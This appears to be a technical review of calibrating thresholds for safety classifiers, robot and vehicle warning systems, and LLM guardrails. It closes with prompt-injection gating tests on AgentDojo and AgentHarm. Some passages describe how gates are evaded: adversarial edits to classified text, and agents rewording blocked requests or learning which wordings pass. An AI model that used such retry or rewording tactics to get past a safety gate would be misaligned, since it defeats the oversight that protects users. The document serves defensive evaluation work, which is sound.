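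Pooling the calibration and test data and splitting them again at random doesn't test the exchangeability assumption either, because shuffling makes the two new parts exchangeable. Noonan cites published results for a text-labelling system with a 95% coverage target. Its coverage averaged 95.0% over 200 random re-splits but was 90.6% on the original test set.

### Attackers who change what the classifier sees

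An attacker can deliberately change the source of inputs. In Ray's model, the attacker may alter the text the classifier reads, but not the proposed action, within a fixed budget such as a number of inserted tokens. Let η be the largest increase in the miss rate that any such alteration can cause at any threshold.

If the miss rate without an attack is at most ε, it is at most ε + η under attack. This applies to both guarantees because η bounds the increase at every threshold, including the deployed one. For an episode of H steps with a tolerated probability q of an unsafe episode, Ray proves that the probability under attack is at most q + Hη. With H = 10 and q = 5%, an attack that adds half a percentage point per step doubles the limit to 10%.

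Developers can restore the original limit by calibrating each step at q/H − η instead of q/H. If η is 0.2 percentage points, the level per step falls from 0.5% to 0.3%, and the smallest usable calibration set grows from 199 to 333 unsafe examples. This works only if η is smaller than q/H and the developer has verified η for every attack within the budget. Testing known attacks gives only a lower bound on η, and the increases Ray measured were far larger than half a percentage point.

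### When blocking changes the next proposal

A chatbot user or an AI agent may try something else after being blocked. Ray's two systems show how much this can change the number of false blocks, even though the systems look the same in recordings made without a gate.

Each system proposes two actions. The first is unsafe with probability, say, one half, and the classifier gives every action the same score. If the gate allows the first action, the second is safe in both systems. If the gate blocks the first action, the second is safe in the first system but unsafe with probability one half in the second system.

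To rule out every unsafe action, the gate must block the first proposal in both systems. It can then allow the second proposal in the first system but must block it in the second. On average, the gate blocks 0.5 safe actions in the first system and 1 in the second.

Retries can also raise the number of misses while the miss rate stays the same. Suppose an agent rewords a blocked request up to nine times, and each version is an independent draw from the same distribution as the calibration examples. At a true miss rate of 5%, the chance that at least one of the ten versions gets through is about 40%. If the agent learns from each block which wording looks harmless, the later versions no longer come from that distribution, and neither guarantee applies to them.

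### Why no guarantee covers every kind of input

Even if all the assumptions hold, both guarantees apply only to an average over unsafe inputs. A developer might prefer to limit the miss probability to 5% for each unsafe input, whatever the source of the data. Vovk proved in 2012 that no useful method can guarantee this when inputs vary continuously. In Duchi's restatement for numerical predictions, any method with such a guarantee must give infinitely wide intervals with probability at least 1 − ε.

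A similar argument applies to classifiers. Two sources of inputs may differ only in one small region, where every input from the first source is safe and every input from the second is unsafe. If the region is small enough, a calibration sample will almost certainly contain nothing from it, so the developer can't tell the sources apart. To keep the guarantee for the second source, the classifier must block inputs in the region at least 95% of the time, and it will then do the same for the first source. This is true of every such region, so the classifier blocks nearly all inputs, including safe ones.

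A weaker statement is possible. In *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, Nicolo Colombo limits the miss probability for most inputs instead of all. Suppose the marginal miss rate is at most 5%. If more than 25% of unsafe inputs had a miss probability above 20%, the average would exceed 0.25 × 20% = 5%. At least 75% of unsafe inputs therefore face a miss probability of at most 20%. In general, for any share s,

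at least 1 − s of the inputs have a miss probability of at most ε/s.

This is Markov's inequality, and it requires only the marginal guarantee. It doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because it leaves a share s of the inputs unprotected and doesn't identify which ones. At s = 5%, the limit reaches 100%, so a kind of attack that makes up 5% of unsafe inputs could get through every time.

Colombo's other bound, based on Cantelli's inequality, replaces ε/s with ε + √(V(1 − s)/s), where V is the variance of the miss probability across inputs. If V is unknown, the developer has to assume its largest possible value, ε(1 − ε). The table gives the limits for ε = 5%.

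| Share of inputs covered | Markov | Cantelli, V unknown | Cantelli, V = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 27% | 15% |
| 75% | 20% | 43% | 22% |
| 90% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 95% | 100% | 100% | 49% |

The Cantelli bound is never better than Markov's when V is unknown, but if V is known to be small, it is better for the large shares that matter most in safety work. Colombo estimated variances between 0.007 and 0.015 on four public data sets. His estimator averages over only a few similar inputs (six for a sample of 1,000), so chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.008 even if every input had the same 5% miss probability. These estimates may therefore consist largely of noise.

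He also proves a version that allows for estimation error, but with 1,000 evaluation inputs and 95% confidence, it adds about 0.13 to the estimated variance. V can't exceed 0.0475 when the average miss rate is 5%, so the Markov bound is the better choice for a data set of this size.

The Markov bound also applies to a threshold already in use if the developer replaces ε with an upper limit on R. Colombo uses the Hoeffding limit, which is 17.3% for 99 examples at 95% confidence, so the limit for three quarters of inputs is 69%. Using the exact limit, which is 9.0% for the fifth-lowest score, lowers the 69% to 36%, and using the second-lowest score lowers it to 20%. For a fixed classifier and threshold, "inputs" must mean kinds of input, such as requests in one language on one topic, because the classifier either blocks a fully specified input or lets it through.

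### Separate thresholds for named harm categories

Developers can get a separate guarantee for each category of unsafe input, such as weapons, fraud or self-harm, if they define the categories in advance. They calibrate each category's threshold only on unsafe examples from that category, so each category needs its own full calibration set.

The table gives the smallest total number of unsafe examples at ε = 5%, spread evenly over the categories. The last column is for a developer who divides δ by the number of categories to be 95% confident that all the thresholds are within their limits at once.

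| Categories | Marginal | (ε, δ) in each, δ = 5% | All limits at once, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 59 | 59 |
| 5 | 95 | 295 | 450 |
| 10 | 190 | 590 | 1,040 |
| 20 | 380 | 1,180 | 2,340 |

The 99 examples of the running example are just enough for a marginal guarantee in each of five categories. With about 20 examples per category, even a threshold at the lowest score gives only 64% confidence in a 5% limit, or 95% confidence in a limit of 13.9%. Rare categories require much more data. If 1% of unsafe inputs belong to a category, a team has to collect about 5,900 unsafe inputs to expect 59 from that category.

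Groups may overlap, as when a developer wants limits for each language and each type of harm. Duchi analyses a method that fits one threshold rule to all the groups together. The margin of error for a group is roughly proportional to the square root of the number of groups divided by the number of calibration examples in that group, so the method still needs examples from each group.

The classifier also has to choose a threshold for an incoming input without knowing its category. If it produces a separate score for each category, it can block an input when any score reaches its threshold. An unsafe input then gets through only if all its scores fall below their thresholds, including the score for its own category, so each category keeps its guarantee. But false blocks accumulate across categories, and Ray's bounds for a gate that blocks when any of several judges flags an input put the combined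 false-block rate between the largest individual rate and the sum of the individual rates. With ten categories that each block 1% of safe inputs, the combined rate is between 1% and 10%.

If the classifier has only one risk score, it can apply the lowest category threshold to every input. This also keeps all the guarantees, but the category the classifier recognises least well then determines how many safe inputs it blocks.

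## Simulations and audits of calibrated thresholds

A developer can check a calibrated threshold by simulation or by audit. A simulation draws many calibration sets from a known source and shows how the resulting thresholds behave. An audit tests the one threshold in use on fresh examples.

### A million calibration draws

Zwart simulated a million calibration draws with sample sizes from 50 to 500. The scores came from a continuous, heavy-tailed distribution, and the tolerated error rate and δ were both 10%. Zwart applied each threshold to a window of 100 inputs and counted more than ten errors as a breach. An error was a true label left out of a prediction set, but the arithmetic is the same for misses.

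The first table covers the standard rank with no correction for confidence. The last column comes from the simulation, and the two before it follow from the Beta distribution.

| Calibration examples (n) | Rank | Draws with R above 10% | Draws with R above 15% | Windows with more than 10 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 43.1% | 11% | 39.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 45.1% | 5.5% | 40.8% |
| 200 | 20 | 46.6% | 1.5% | 41.3% |
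| 500 | 50 | 47.8% | 0.04% | 41.5% |

As with the 5% target earlier, with more calibration data R rarely exceeds the target by much, but it exceeds the target no less often, because the standard rank controls only the average of R. The share of breached windows also levels off, because even a threshold with a true miss rate of exactly 10% lets through more than ten of 100 unsafe inputs 41.7% of the time.

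The second table compares this rule with two corrections, Zwart's finite-window rule and one that subtracts the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz margin from the 10% target.

| n | Rule | Rank | Average miss rate | Draws with R above 10% | Windows with more than 10 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | standard | 10 | 9.9% | 45.1% | 40.8% |
| 100 | finite-window | 6 | 5.9% | 5.8% | 9.6% |
| 100 | Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | 1 | 1.0% | under 0.01% | 0.04% |
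| 500 | standard | 50 | 10.0% | 47.8% | 41.5% |
| 500 | finite-window | 34 | 6.8% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 500 | Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | 22 | 4.4% | under 0.01% | 1.0% |

The finite-window rule's breach rate is close to the 10% it allows. With 500 examples, nearly all of its breaches come from chance variation within the window, since R itself exceeds 10% in only one draw in 200.

At n = 100, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz margin is 12.2 percentage points, which exceeds the 10% target, so no rank qualifies and the simulation falls back on the lowest score. That row has almost no breaches because of this fallback, so it provides little evidence about the bound. Zwart calls the correction one-sided, but the levels in the paper match the two-sided formula. The one-sided formula would allow rank 26 instead of 22 at n = 500, still well below 34.

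A second simulation, with a different score distribution, gives nearly the same result. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) calibrated prediction intervals 10,000 times on errors that followed a folded normal distribution. With 100 calibration examples and a target error rate of 10%, about 46% of the predictors had a true error rate above 10%, and about 10% had one above 14%.

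Zwart also compared the three rules on real data from twelve Tox21 toxicity tests, using 100 random splits of each. The predictor returned one label for a molecule, or both if it was undecided. The average number of labels was 1.41 under the standard rule, 1.54 under the corrected rule and 1.78 under the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz rule, so the more cautious rules left many more molecules undecided.

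### Auditing a frozen threshold

For an audit, the developer freezes the threshold, collects unsafe examples that played no part in training or calibration, and counts how many the classifier misses. Once the threshold is fixed, each independent fresh example has the same probability R of getting through, so the count follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson method, published in 1934, converts the count into an exact limit. For j misses among A examples, the upper limit at confidence 1 − δ is the rate x that solves

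P(Bin(A, x) ≤ j) = δ.

Suppose the developer in the running example sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest of 99 calibration scores. The 95% upper limit on the true miss rate is then 9.0%. The developer next audits the threshold on 200 fresh unsafe examples. Four misses would lower the limit to 4.5%, confirming the 5% target, but five would lower it only to 5.2%, which is not enough. If the true miss rate is 9%, as it was for team E, the audit will find about 18 misses. The 95% lower limit is then 5.9%, so the developer can conclude that the threshold exceeds its target, which the calibration set could not have shown.

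A threshold is likely to pass this audit only if its true miss rate is well below the target. One that misses 2% of unsafe inputs passes 63% of the time, and one that misses 3% passes 28% of the time. A failed audit therefore shows only that 200 examples were too few to rule out an R above 5%.

The developer also has to fix the size of the audit in advance. Suppose the developer tests 59 examples and approves the threshold if there are no misses. Otherwise, the developer extends the audit to 93 examples and allows one miss, then to 124 and allows two if there are still too many misses. Using any one of these tests alone, the developer would approve a threshold with a 5% miss rate at most 5% of the time, but using all three in sequence raises this to 9.3%.

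Some recent work builds an audit into its design. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, prove marginal guarantees for detectors of AI-written text and add separate bounds for an independent audit. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating closed-loop AI systems, sets its pass criterion in advance, requiring the exact 95% upper limit on false admissions to be at most 20%. It counts distinct physical components instead of individual observations to avoid treating near-copies as independent evidence. Fourteen components without a false admission are enough to meet this criterion. The protocol also forbids changing the safety count after a disappointing result elsewhere in the experiment.

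### Why the calibration set can't serve as the audit

All five teams in the earlier example had four of their 99 calibration examples below the threshold, so an audit on those examples would give every team a miss rate of 4 in 99. Zwart makes the same point by showing that the examples are dependent. The total number of misses is fixed, so one more miss among some examples means one fewer among the rest, and the results are no longer independent trials with probability R.

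Leave-one-out estimates don't solve this for the miss rate. The developer removes one example, sets the threshold from the other 98, checks the removed example, and repeats this for all 99. The standard rank for 98 examples is 4, which produces exactly four misses whatever the scores. Keeping rank 5 produces exactly five.

The method is more informative about quantities that the rank doesn't determine. On one Tox21 test, Zwart estimated by leave-one-out that inactive molecules with a wrong label made up 7.3% of the total, and an independent audit gave 7.0%. For inactive molecules left undecided, the estimate was 16.3% and the audit gave 20.1%. Zwart offers no strong guarantee for these estimates and recommends a proper audit for certification. Estimating a safety classifier's false-block rate requires neither method, because safe examples aren't used to set the threshold. If the developer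 also kept them out of training, the developer can use them directly as an audit set.

Reusing data does more harm when the developer has already used it to choose among several options. In a simulation from *ProxyGuard* (2026), which concerns methods for releasing data, a program picked the best-looking of 20 candidates and validated it on the same data. In 43.5% of 5,000 trials, it approved a candidate that failed the requirements, compared with 3.1% when the validation data was withheld until after the choice. The same problem arises when a developer fails an audit, lowers the threshold and tests it again on the same examples.

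### Conformal guarantees and audits in reachability analysis

Engineers use reachability analysis to predict which states a system can reach, so they can check that it avoids dangerous ones. Several published checks of this kind applied the calibration-conditional theorem to the observed number of failures. Coppola and Mazo (2025) object in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* that the theorem requires the error level to be fixed before anyone sees the data.

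They also stress that the theorem describes the calibrated system, not the underlying classifier. Suppose a classifier outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" and misses 10% of unsafe inputs, and a developer sets its threshold at the lowest score among 59 unsafe inputs. In 99.8% of draws, the classifier labels at least one of the 59 inputs "safe", so the threshold drops to that score and the system blocks everything. The (5%, 5%) guarantee holds, although the classifier's miss rate is twice the target. To learn the classifier's own miss rate, the developer needs a binomial interval.

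Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, measured the penalty for correcting the first error. They simulated a Duffing oscillator, a simple system with chaotic motion, and fitted an ellipse to 1,500 sampled states. They counted a new state outside the ellipse as an error. They set δ at one in a billion and averaged the upper limits on the error rate over 50 trials.

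| Test examples | Audit (binomial limit) | Conformal limit, corrected for using the observed count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2.26% | 2.80% |
| 15,000 | 0.73% | 0.84% |

The correction is a union bound over every possible number of errors, so it divides δ by one more than the number of test examples. In the running example, it would raise the limit for four misses from 9.0% to 15.0%. If the developer fixed the threshold before the test, the Clopper–Pearson limit does not need this correction.

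Dietrich and colleagues also compare conformal calibration with scenario optimization, which here means discarding a permitted number of extreme points and drawing the boundary around the rest. This comparison is less favourable to conformal calibration than it should be. With 1,047 examples, a 5% error level and the same δ, scenario optimization discarded six points and barely changed the region, while the conformal method shrank it considerably. With 72,347 examples, the two regions were nearly identical. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction needs more data.

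But the two methods met different requirements at the smaller size. The conformal region used the standard rank, so its error rate was 5% on average, with a bound of about 10% at the stated confidence. Scenario optimization kept the error rate itself, not just its average, below 5%. Under that stricter requirement, the exact binomial rule would leave out 15 of the 1,047 points, while scenario optimization, which used an approximate formula, discarded six. The conformal region's disadvantage therefore comes from the choice of rank, not from conformal calibration.

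Their practical advice still holds for safety classifiers. A developer who already has a satisfactory threshold should audit it, and one who still needs a threshold should calibrate.

### Spending scarce unsafe examples

Suppose a developer has 199 unsafe examples and wants 95% confidence in a true miss rate of at most 5%. The developer can use all of them for calibration or hold back about half for an audit. An audit of 100 examples confirms the target only if the classifier misses at most one.

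| Plan | Average miss rate of the threshold | Chance of confirming the 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate on 199, rank 5 | 2.5% | no audit needed |
| Calibrate on 99, rank 1, audit on 100 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Calibrate on 99, rank 2, audit on 100 | 2.0% | 50% |
| Calibrate on 99, rank 5, audit on 100 | 5.0% | 10% |

If the data are i.i.d., calibrating on all the examples is clearly better than holding some out for an audit. It gives the required confidence without the risk of a failed audit, and it blocks fewer safe inputs than the plans with ranks 1 and 2. An audit on examples from the same pool mostly checks what the theory already guarantees.

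An audit is useful because the data may not be i.i.d. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues recommend a fresh test set with a Clopper–Pearson interval because calibration data and later inputs rarely match as well as one would hope. The audit examples then have to come from the deployment itself. If a shift has raised the miss rate to 8.9%, as in the earlier example, the threshold passes an audit of 100 such examples about once in a thousand times.

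Unsafe examples take a lot of labeling to find. If 1% of inputs are unsafe, reviewers have to label about 10,000 randomly chosen inputs to find 100 unsafe ones. They have to include inputs that the classifier let through, because reviewing only blocked inputs would always give a miss rate of zero. A developer with few unsafe examples should therefore use all of them for calibration and label new inputs from real traffic for the audit.

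### What a simulation leaves out

At n = 100, Zwart's simulated breach rate for the standard rule was 40.75%, and the formula gives 40.71%. This is good evidence that the formula and the code are right, but it provides no evidence about any real classifier, because the program drew the calibration scores and later scores independently from one distribution. Randomly splitting the Tox21 data also makes the two parts exchangeable.

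A routine model update can make a classifier's scores in deployment differ from those used to calibrate its threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze it, and replaced the underlying model with an updated version while keeping the prompts the same. Across 18 comparisons, the false-block rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

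Checking how well the probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, a common quality check, would have missed this. The ranking was almost exactly as good as before, but the update had moved the scores relative to the fixed threshold. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the false-block rate to its target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase, without new labels. A developer who calibrates on unsafe examples can likewise run the stored examples through the updated model and recalculate the threshold. An audit from before the update no longer applies, because it tested a different system.

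## Experiments with warning systems for vehicles, robots and aircraft

A marginal guarantee bounds an average over calibration sets, so researchers can test it only by calibrating many times. In published tests of warning systems, researchers differ in how many times they recalibrate and in which guarantee they claim. A false alarm in these systems corresponds to a false block by a safety classifier.

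### Driver alerts and robot grasps

Luo and colleagues made an early case for using the marginal guarantee in safety alarms. They asked whether a developer with about 30 examples of dangerous situations could build a useful warning system with a provable 5% miss rate.

The method needs a model that predicts what will happen next and a score for how safe the prediction looks, such as the distance to the nearest car. The developer gathers past cases that turned out to be dangerous and scores the model's prediction for each. The system then warns about a new situation unless it looks safer than nearly all of those cases. This is split calibration with the scale reversed. When ε(n + 1) is a whole number, the method's rule is one rank more cautious than the standard one, so in the running example it would use rank 4 and miss 4% on average. The method breaks ties with a new random number for each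 situation, which avoids the all-or-nothing deployments in Vovk's example.

For the driver alerts, the off-the-shelf model Trajectron++ predicted the paths of surrounding traffic. The score was a distance weighted so that road users in the car's direction of travel counted as closer than those to the side. The nuScenes data set has 952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and the Lyft data set has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds. Trajectories from the same scene are correlated, so Luo and colleagues took only one from each scene.

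The calibration sets contained 50 to 70 dangerous examples from nuScenes and about 50 from Lyft. The results of each experiment were averaged over 100 random splits of the data, with recalibration for each split. The average miss rate stayed within the theoretical bound and within one or two percentage points of the target. On nuScenes, the false-alarm rate was well below 1%.

In the grasping test, a neural network estimated the probability that a robot gripper would pick up an object and carry it, and the system had to warn of failures. Over 100 random splits, a target miss rate of 5% gave a 5% miss rate and an 11% false alarm rate, while a target of 10% gave rates of 10% and 4%. When Luo and colleagues replaced the network's estimates with random numbers, the miss rate still met its bound, but the system raised false alarms in 90% to 95% of safe cases.

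These averages test the marginal claim, but random splitting makes that claim true by construction. The false-alarm rates are more informative because no theorem predicts them. The averages also don't show how individual thresholds perform. With 60 dangerous examples and a 5% target, the rule selects rank 3. By the binomial formula, the true miss rate then exceeds 5% in about 42% of calibration draws and exceeds 10% in about 5% of them.

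### The driver and the fleet

Luo and colleagues defend the marginal guarantee mainly for individual drivers, who rarely face more than one imminent collision, and accept that it suits a large fleet less well.

They don't regard this as a defect of the method, because driving data come in sequences and nearby moments resemble each other, so failures will be correlated whatever method sets the threshold. A guarantee that requires independent data wouldn't apply, and they consider a weaker guarantee better than none. They also suggest that users worried about simultaneous failures could buy insurance.

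The argument holds for the driver. With 60 calibration examples and rank 3, the system has a 4.9% chance of failing to warn of one danger and a 0.32% chance of failing to warn of both of two dangers. If the failures were independent, the second figure would be 0.24%, a difference too small for a driver to notice.

For the company, the argument leaves out that all its cars share one threshold. Suppose the cars meet 10,000 dangers, each in a different scene and unrelated to the others. The expected number of missed warnings is 492. If misses were independent, the standard deviation would be 22, but with one shared threshold it is about 275. Roughly one such company in twenty would have more than 1,000 missed warnings.

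Insuring a single fleet does not spread the risk from its calibration draw, because the insurer takes on all the misses that draw causes. To spread the risk, the insurer would have to cover several fleets whose makers had calibrated their warning systems separately.

### The test for correlated failures

Luo and colleagues also checked whether failures are correlated in practice. For the Lyft data, the variance of the miss rate over the 100 splits was below 0.003 at every target. They concluded that users need not worry much about correlated failures as long as the inputs are not highly correlated.

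The variances look small partly because they are in squared units. At a target of 4%, the reported variance of 0.0019 corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the miss rate. The table compares the reported spread with two predictions. Both assume 50 dangerous examples in the calibration set and 50 in the test set, since the two Lyft splits are the same size.

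| Target miss rate | Reported standard deviation | Predicted, independent misses | Predicted, shared threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.1 points | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 4% | 4.4 points | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 6% | 3.7 points | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| 8% | 4.8 points | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 4.9 points | 4.2 | 5.9 |

At all five targets, the reported spread is larger than it would be if misses were independent. On average, the five variances imply a correlation between misses of about 1.7%. A shared threshold calibrated on 50 examples produces a correlation of 1/52, or 1.9%. The comparison is rough, because the counts are approximate and variances estimated from 100 splits are noisy, but the results fit the dependence created by a shared calibration draw.

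The test could detect this dependence because each trial drew a new calibration set. But with about 50 dangers per trial, sharing a threshold only doubles the variance, which is easy to overlook. With 10,000 dangers, it would multiply the variance by about 190.

The test rules out extreme correlation. If all the warnings in a trial failed or worked together, the variance at a 4% target would be 0.038, about 20 times the reported figure. But each scene contributed only one trajectory, so the test could not detect dependence between moments in the same scene, which was the kind Luo and colleagues had given as the company's reason for concern.

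### An alert for test pilots

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* applies the marginal guarantee to manoeuvres with an aircraft whose exact handling is still unknown. In the simulated manoeuvre, the pilot holds full rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A flight becomes unsafe when sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor has to warn at least a quarter of a second earlier.

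The simulator draws each flight's aircraft parameters at random from a known range. A linear model predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, and the monitor compares this prediction with recorded unsafe and safe states. The pilot sees a conformal p-value, which here rises with the danger, and should abort when the p-value reaches ε.

The researchers built the monitor ten times, each time from 50 unsafe simulated flights, and tested it on 500 flights. The average miss rate was below ε across the range of targets. For one alternative score it slightly exceeded the bound, which they attribute to averaging over few fits. This is plausible because, if the true miss rate varied as it does under split calibration, the average of ten monitors at a 10% target would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, even with unlimited test flights. Ten calibration sets therefore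 test the marginal claim but would not reveal a small violation.

The monitor uses the same 50 unsafe flights as reference points for its score and for calibration, so it is a form of full conformal prediction. The general theory therefore gives no useful guarantee for the particular 50 flights drawn, although Vovk's experiment with handwritten digits suggests that nearest-neighbour methods may be steady in practice.

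A shortage of unsafe flights is a weak reason to accept the marginal guarantee here, since the developer decides how many to simulate. With several thousand, the developer could use separate sets for the score and for calibration, and the (ε, δ) rule would add few false alarms. The harder problem is that a test programme flies the same aircraft repeatedly. The guarantee applies to an aircraft drawn at random from the simulated range, so if the monitor works badly for the aircraft being tested, it may fail on many of its flights.

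### A robot that may spill rice

In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) calibrated an intervention threshold for a robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle. If the bottle contains rice, tilting it causes a spill. A world model, a neural network that predicts the results of the robot's actions, estimates the probability of a spill over the next few movements. When the estimate reaches the threshold, the robot switches to a fallback such as holding still. One version of the model used only camera images, and the other also used data from a touch sensor.

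They calibrated both versions on 50 recorded spills, with a marginal guarantee at 12%. The threshold was the sixth-lowest predicted spill probability among the 50, which was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. They then ran each version 50 times with a filled bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

| Model | Spills with a filled bottle | Needless fallbacks with an empty bottle |
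|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 82% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 40% |

At the same observed miss rate, the touch sensor halved the number of needless fallbacks. The camera-only model had given many real spills a low probability, so calibration had to set its threshold very low.

The miss rates provide much less evidence. They come from a single calibration set, so they can't test the marginal guarantee. For the installed thresholds, seven spills in 50 trials give a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 27%, which is too wide to show whether the 12% target was met. In theory, with 50 calibration examples and the threshold at the sixth-lowest score, the true miss rate exceeds 12% in about 44% of calibration draws and is below about 20% in 95% of them. A developer who wanted 95% confidence in the 12% limit would need to set the threshold at the second-lowest score, which would lower the average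 miss rate to 3.9% but probably cause more needless fallbacks.

A bound on missed warnings, including either conformal guarantee, does not cover what a robot does after the alarm. Another experiment by Kim and colleagues shows this limit. A robot held a pan of wax over a hot plate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. The researchers used a fixed threshold without conformal calibration. The camera-only system failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials because it had learned to avoid seeing melted wax rather than to avoid the heat. With an infrared camera, it lifted the pan every time.

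### Confidence in one calibration set

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) brought the guarantee for a fixed calibration set to robotics. Its system, KnowNo, uses a language model to propose next steps for a robot and keeps those whose score passes a calibrated threshold. If exactly one step remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person. An error occurs when the correct step is not among those kept, for example when a person says "the bowl", only the plastic one is safe to microwave, and the step that uses it was dropped.

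The marginal guarantee holds for each new input taken alone, even when the calibration set is reused. Ren and colleagues go too far in arguing that a user who relies on it needs a fresh calibration set for each new test, since fresh sets would only remove the dependence between errors. But they are right to use Vovk's Beta distribution for a robot that keeps its threshold. With 400 calibration examples, they get 99% confidence in the success rate.

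For a tolerated error rate of 15%, the calibration-conditional guarantee requires using rank 44 instead of rank 60, which lowers the average error rate from 15% to 11%. The drop is small because the sample is large. Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks. In multi-step tasks, each sequence is scored by its least certain correct step, much as Ray later did for an agent's episodes.

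In 50 trials of sorting toy food with a real robot arm, the prediction set contained the correct step at every stage in 76% of trials, against a target of 75%. The robot asked for help in 92% of trials. In an office kitchen, 87% of plans succeeded, against a target of 85%. Ren and colleagues report results for one calibration set per setting. That is enough to check an installed threshold if the test is long, but checking the 99% confidence would have required recalibrating hundreds of times.

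Many robot monitors guarantee a bound on false alarms but not on misses. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates a detector for a two-armed robot using only normal runs. The detector's threshold is an average over 32 random splits of those runs. Averaging makes the threshold depend less on any one split, but an unrepresentative set of runs would affect all 32 thresholds.

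In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) use Learn then Test to find an alarm threshold that, with 90% confidence (δ = 10%), limits false alarms and detects a required share of failures before they happen. If no threshold meets both requirements, the method returns none. Bounding both errors also limits the share of alarms that are false. For example, if 1% of runs fail and the monitor catches 95% of failures and flags 1% of successful runs, about half of its alarms are real.

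Across 14 runs with different splits of simulated tasks, the method returned no threshold in four to seven runs, depending on the target. In the remaining runs, both targets were met on familiar tasks. This is consistent with the guarantee but is weak evidence for 90% confidence, since ten thresholds that each had a 10% chance of failing would all succeed 35% of the time. The 10% failure probability, δ, also covers all calibration draws, including those that yield no threshold, so if half yield none, up to 20% of the returned thresholds could violate a target.

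Podolinsky and colleagues also calibrated the same monitor with a standard conformal method, which met its false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks. They warn that such methods can give a false sense of safety, but these figures are roughly consistent with a marginal guarantee, since a valid marginal method is expected to meet its target in only slightly more than half of calibration draws. On unfamiliar tasks, where neither guarantee applies, the standard method met its target in at most 21% of runs. Thresholds from Learn then Test met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of runs and the early-detection target in 57% to 90%.

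## Experiments with language-model guardrails and tool-call gates

A developer can store a language-model guardrail's scores and recalibrate it hundreds of times with almost no computation. New unsafe examples are much harder to get, and a shortage of them explains several of the results below.

### Twenty-three judges and 35 unsafe instructions

Ray took test items from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents work with email, banking, travel and messaging tools while an attacker hides instructions in the text the agents read, an attack called prompt injection. The items are 97 instructions from users, counted as safe, and 35 from attackers, counted as unsafe. Twenty-three language models served as judges, and each gave every instruction a risk score. Ray split the items in half 500 times, each time calibrating each judge's threshold on one half and testing it on the other.

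At a 5% target, every judge's threshold blocked everything. Splitting the 35 unsafe instructions in half left 17 or 18 in each half, and the standard rank for 18 examples is 0.05 × 19 = 0.95, which rounds down to zero. Even the marginal guarantee needs 19 examples. A perfect judge would also have blocked everything, so the result doesn't measure the judges' quality. Three more unsafe instructions, 38 in all, would have given each half the 19 it needed.

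At a 10% target, the threshold is the lowest unsafe score in the calibration half. With Gemma-2-9B, Ray's reference judge, the average miss rate was 1.0% and the false-block rate was 78%. Without ties, the average miss rate at this rank would be between 5% and 6%. Ties probably explain the 1.0% rate, since the judges' scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100 and the gate blocks everything that scores exactly at the threshold.

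At a 20% target, the rank is 3 and Gemma's average miss rate was 13.8%. Ray does not count this as a success because the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, above the target. Ray computed this limit for all 92 combinations of 23 judges and four targets. The threshold blocked everything in 24 combinations. The limit was at or below the target in 26, and in the other 42 only the average miss rate was.

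These figures are averages over many thresholds, so a developer who installed just one could claim less. With 18 unsafe examples and the threshold at the lowest score, the true miss rate exceeds 10% in 15% of calibration draws, and its 95% upper limit is about 15%. With the threshold at the third-lowest score, the true miss rate exceeds 20% in 27% of draws, and its upper limit is about 31%.

The false-block rate was high partly because the judges read the instructions without the surrounding conversation, and an attacker's request to send a payment can look just like a user's. In a separate test, Ray showed judges 123 pairs of tool calls. The calls and instructions within each pair were identical, but one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted text. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the version from untrusted text the higher score in 116 pairs, while a judge with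 3 billion parameters gave both versions the same score in 108 pairs.

False blocks were rarer on easier items. On 60 tool calls that Ray wrote and labelled, a 7-billion-parameter judge calibrated to a 10% target missed 6.4% of unsafe calls and blocked 3% of safe ones. AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks, had enough unsafe examples to avoid blocking everything, but false blocks remained common. At a 10% target, the judge Command A missed 3% of harmful tasks and blocked 38% of harmless ones. At a 20% target, both rates were 16%.

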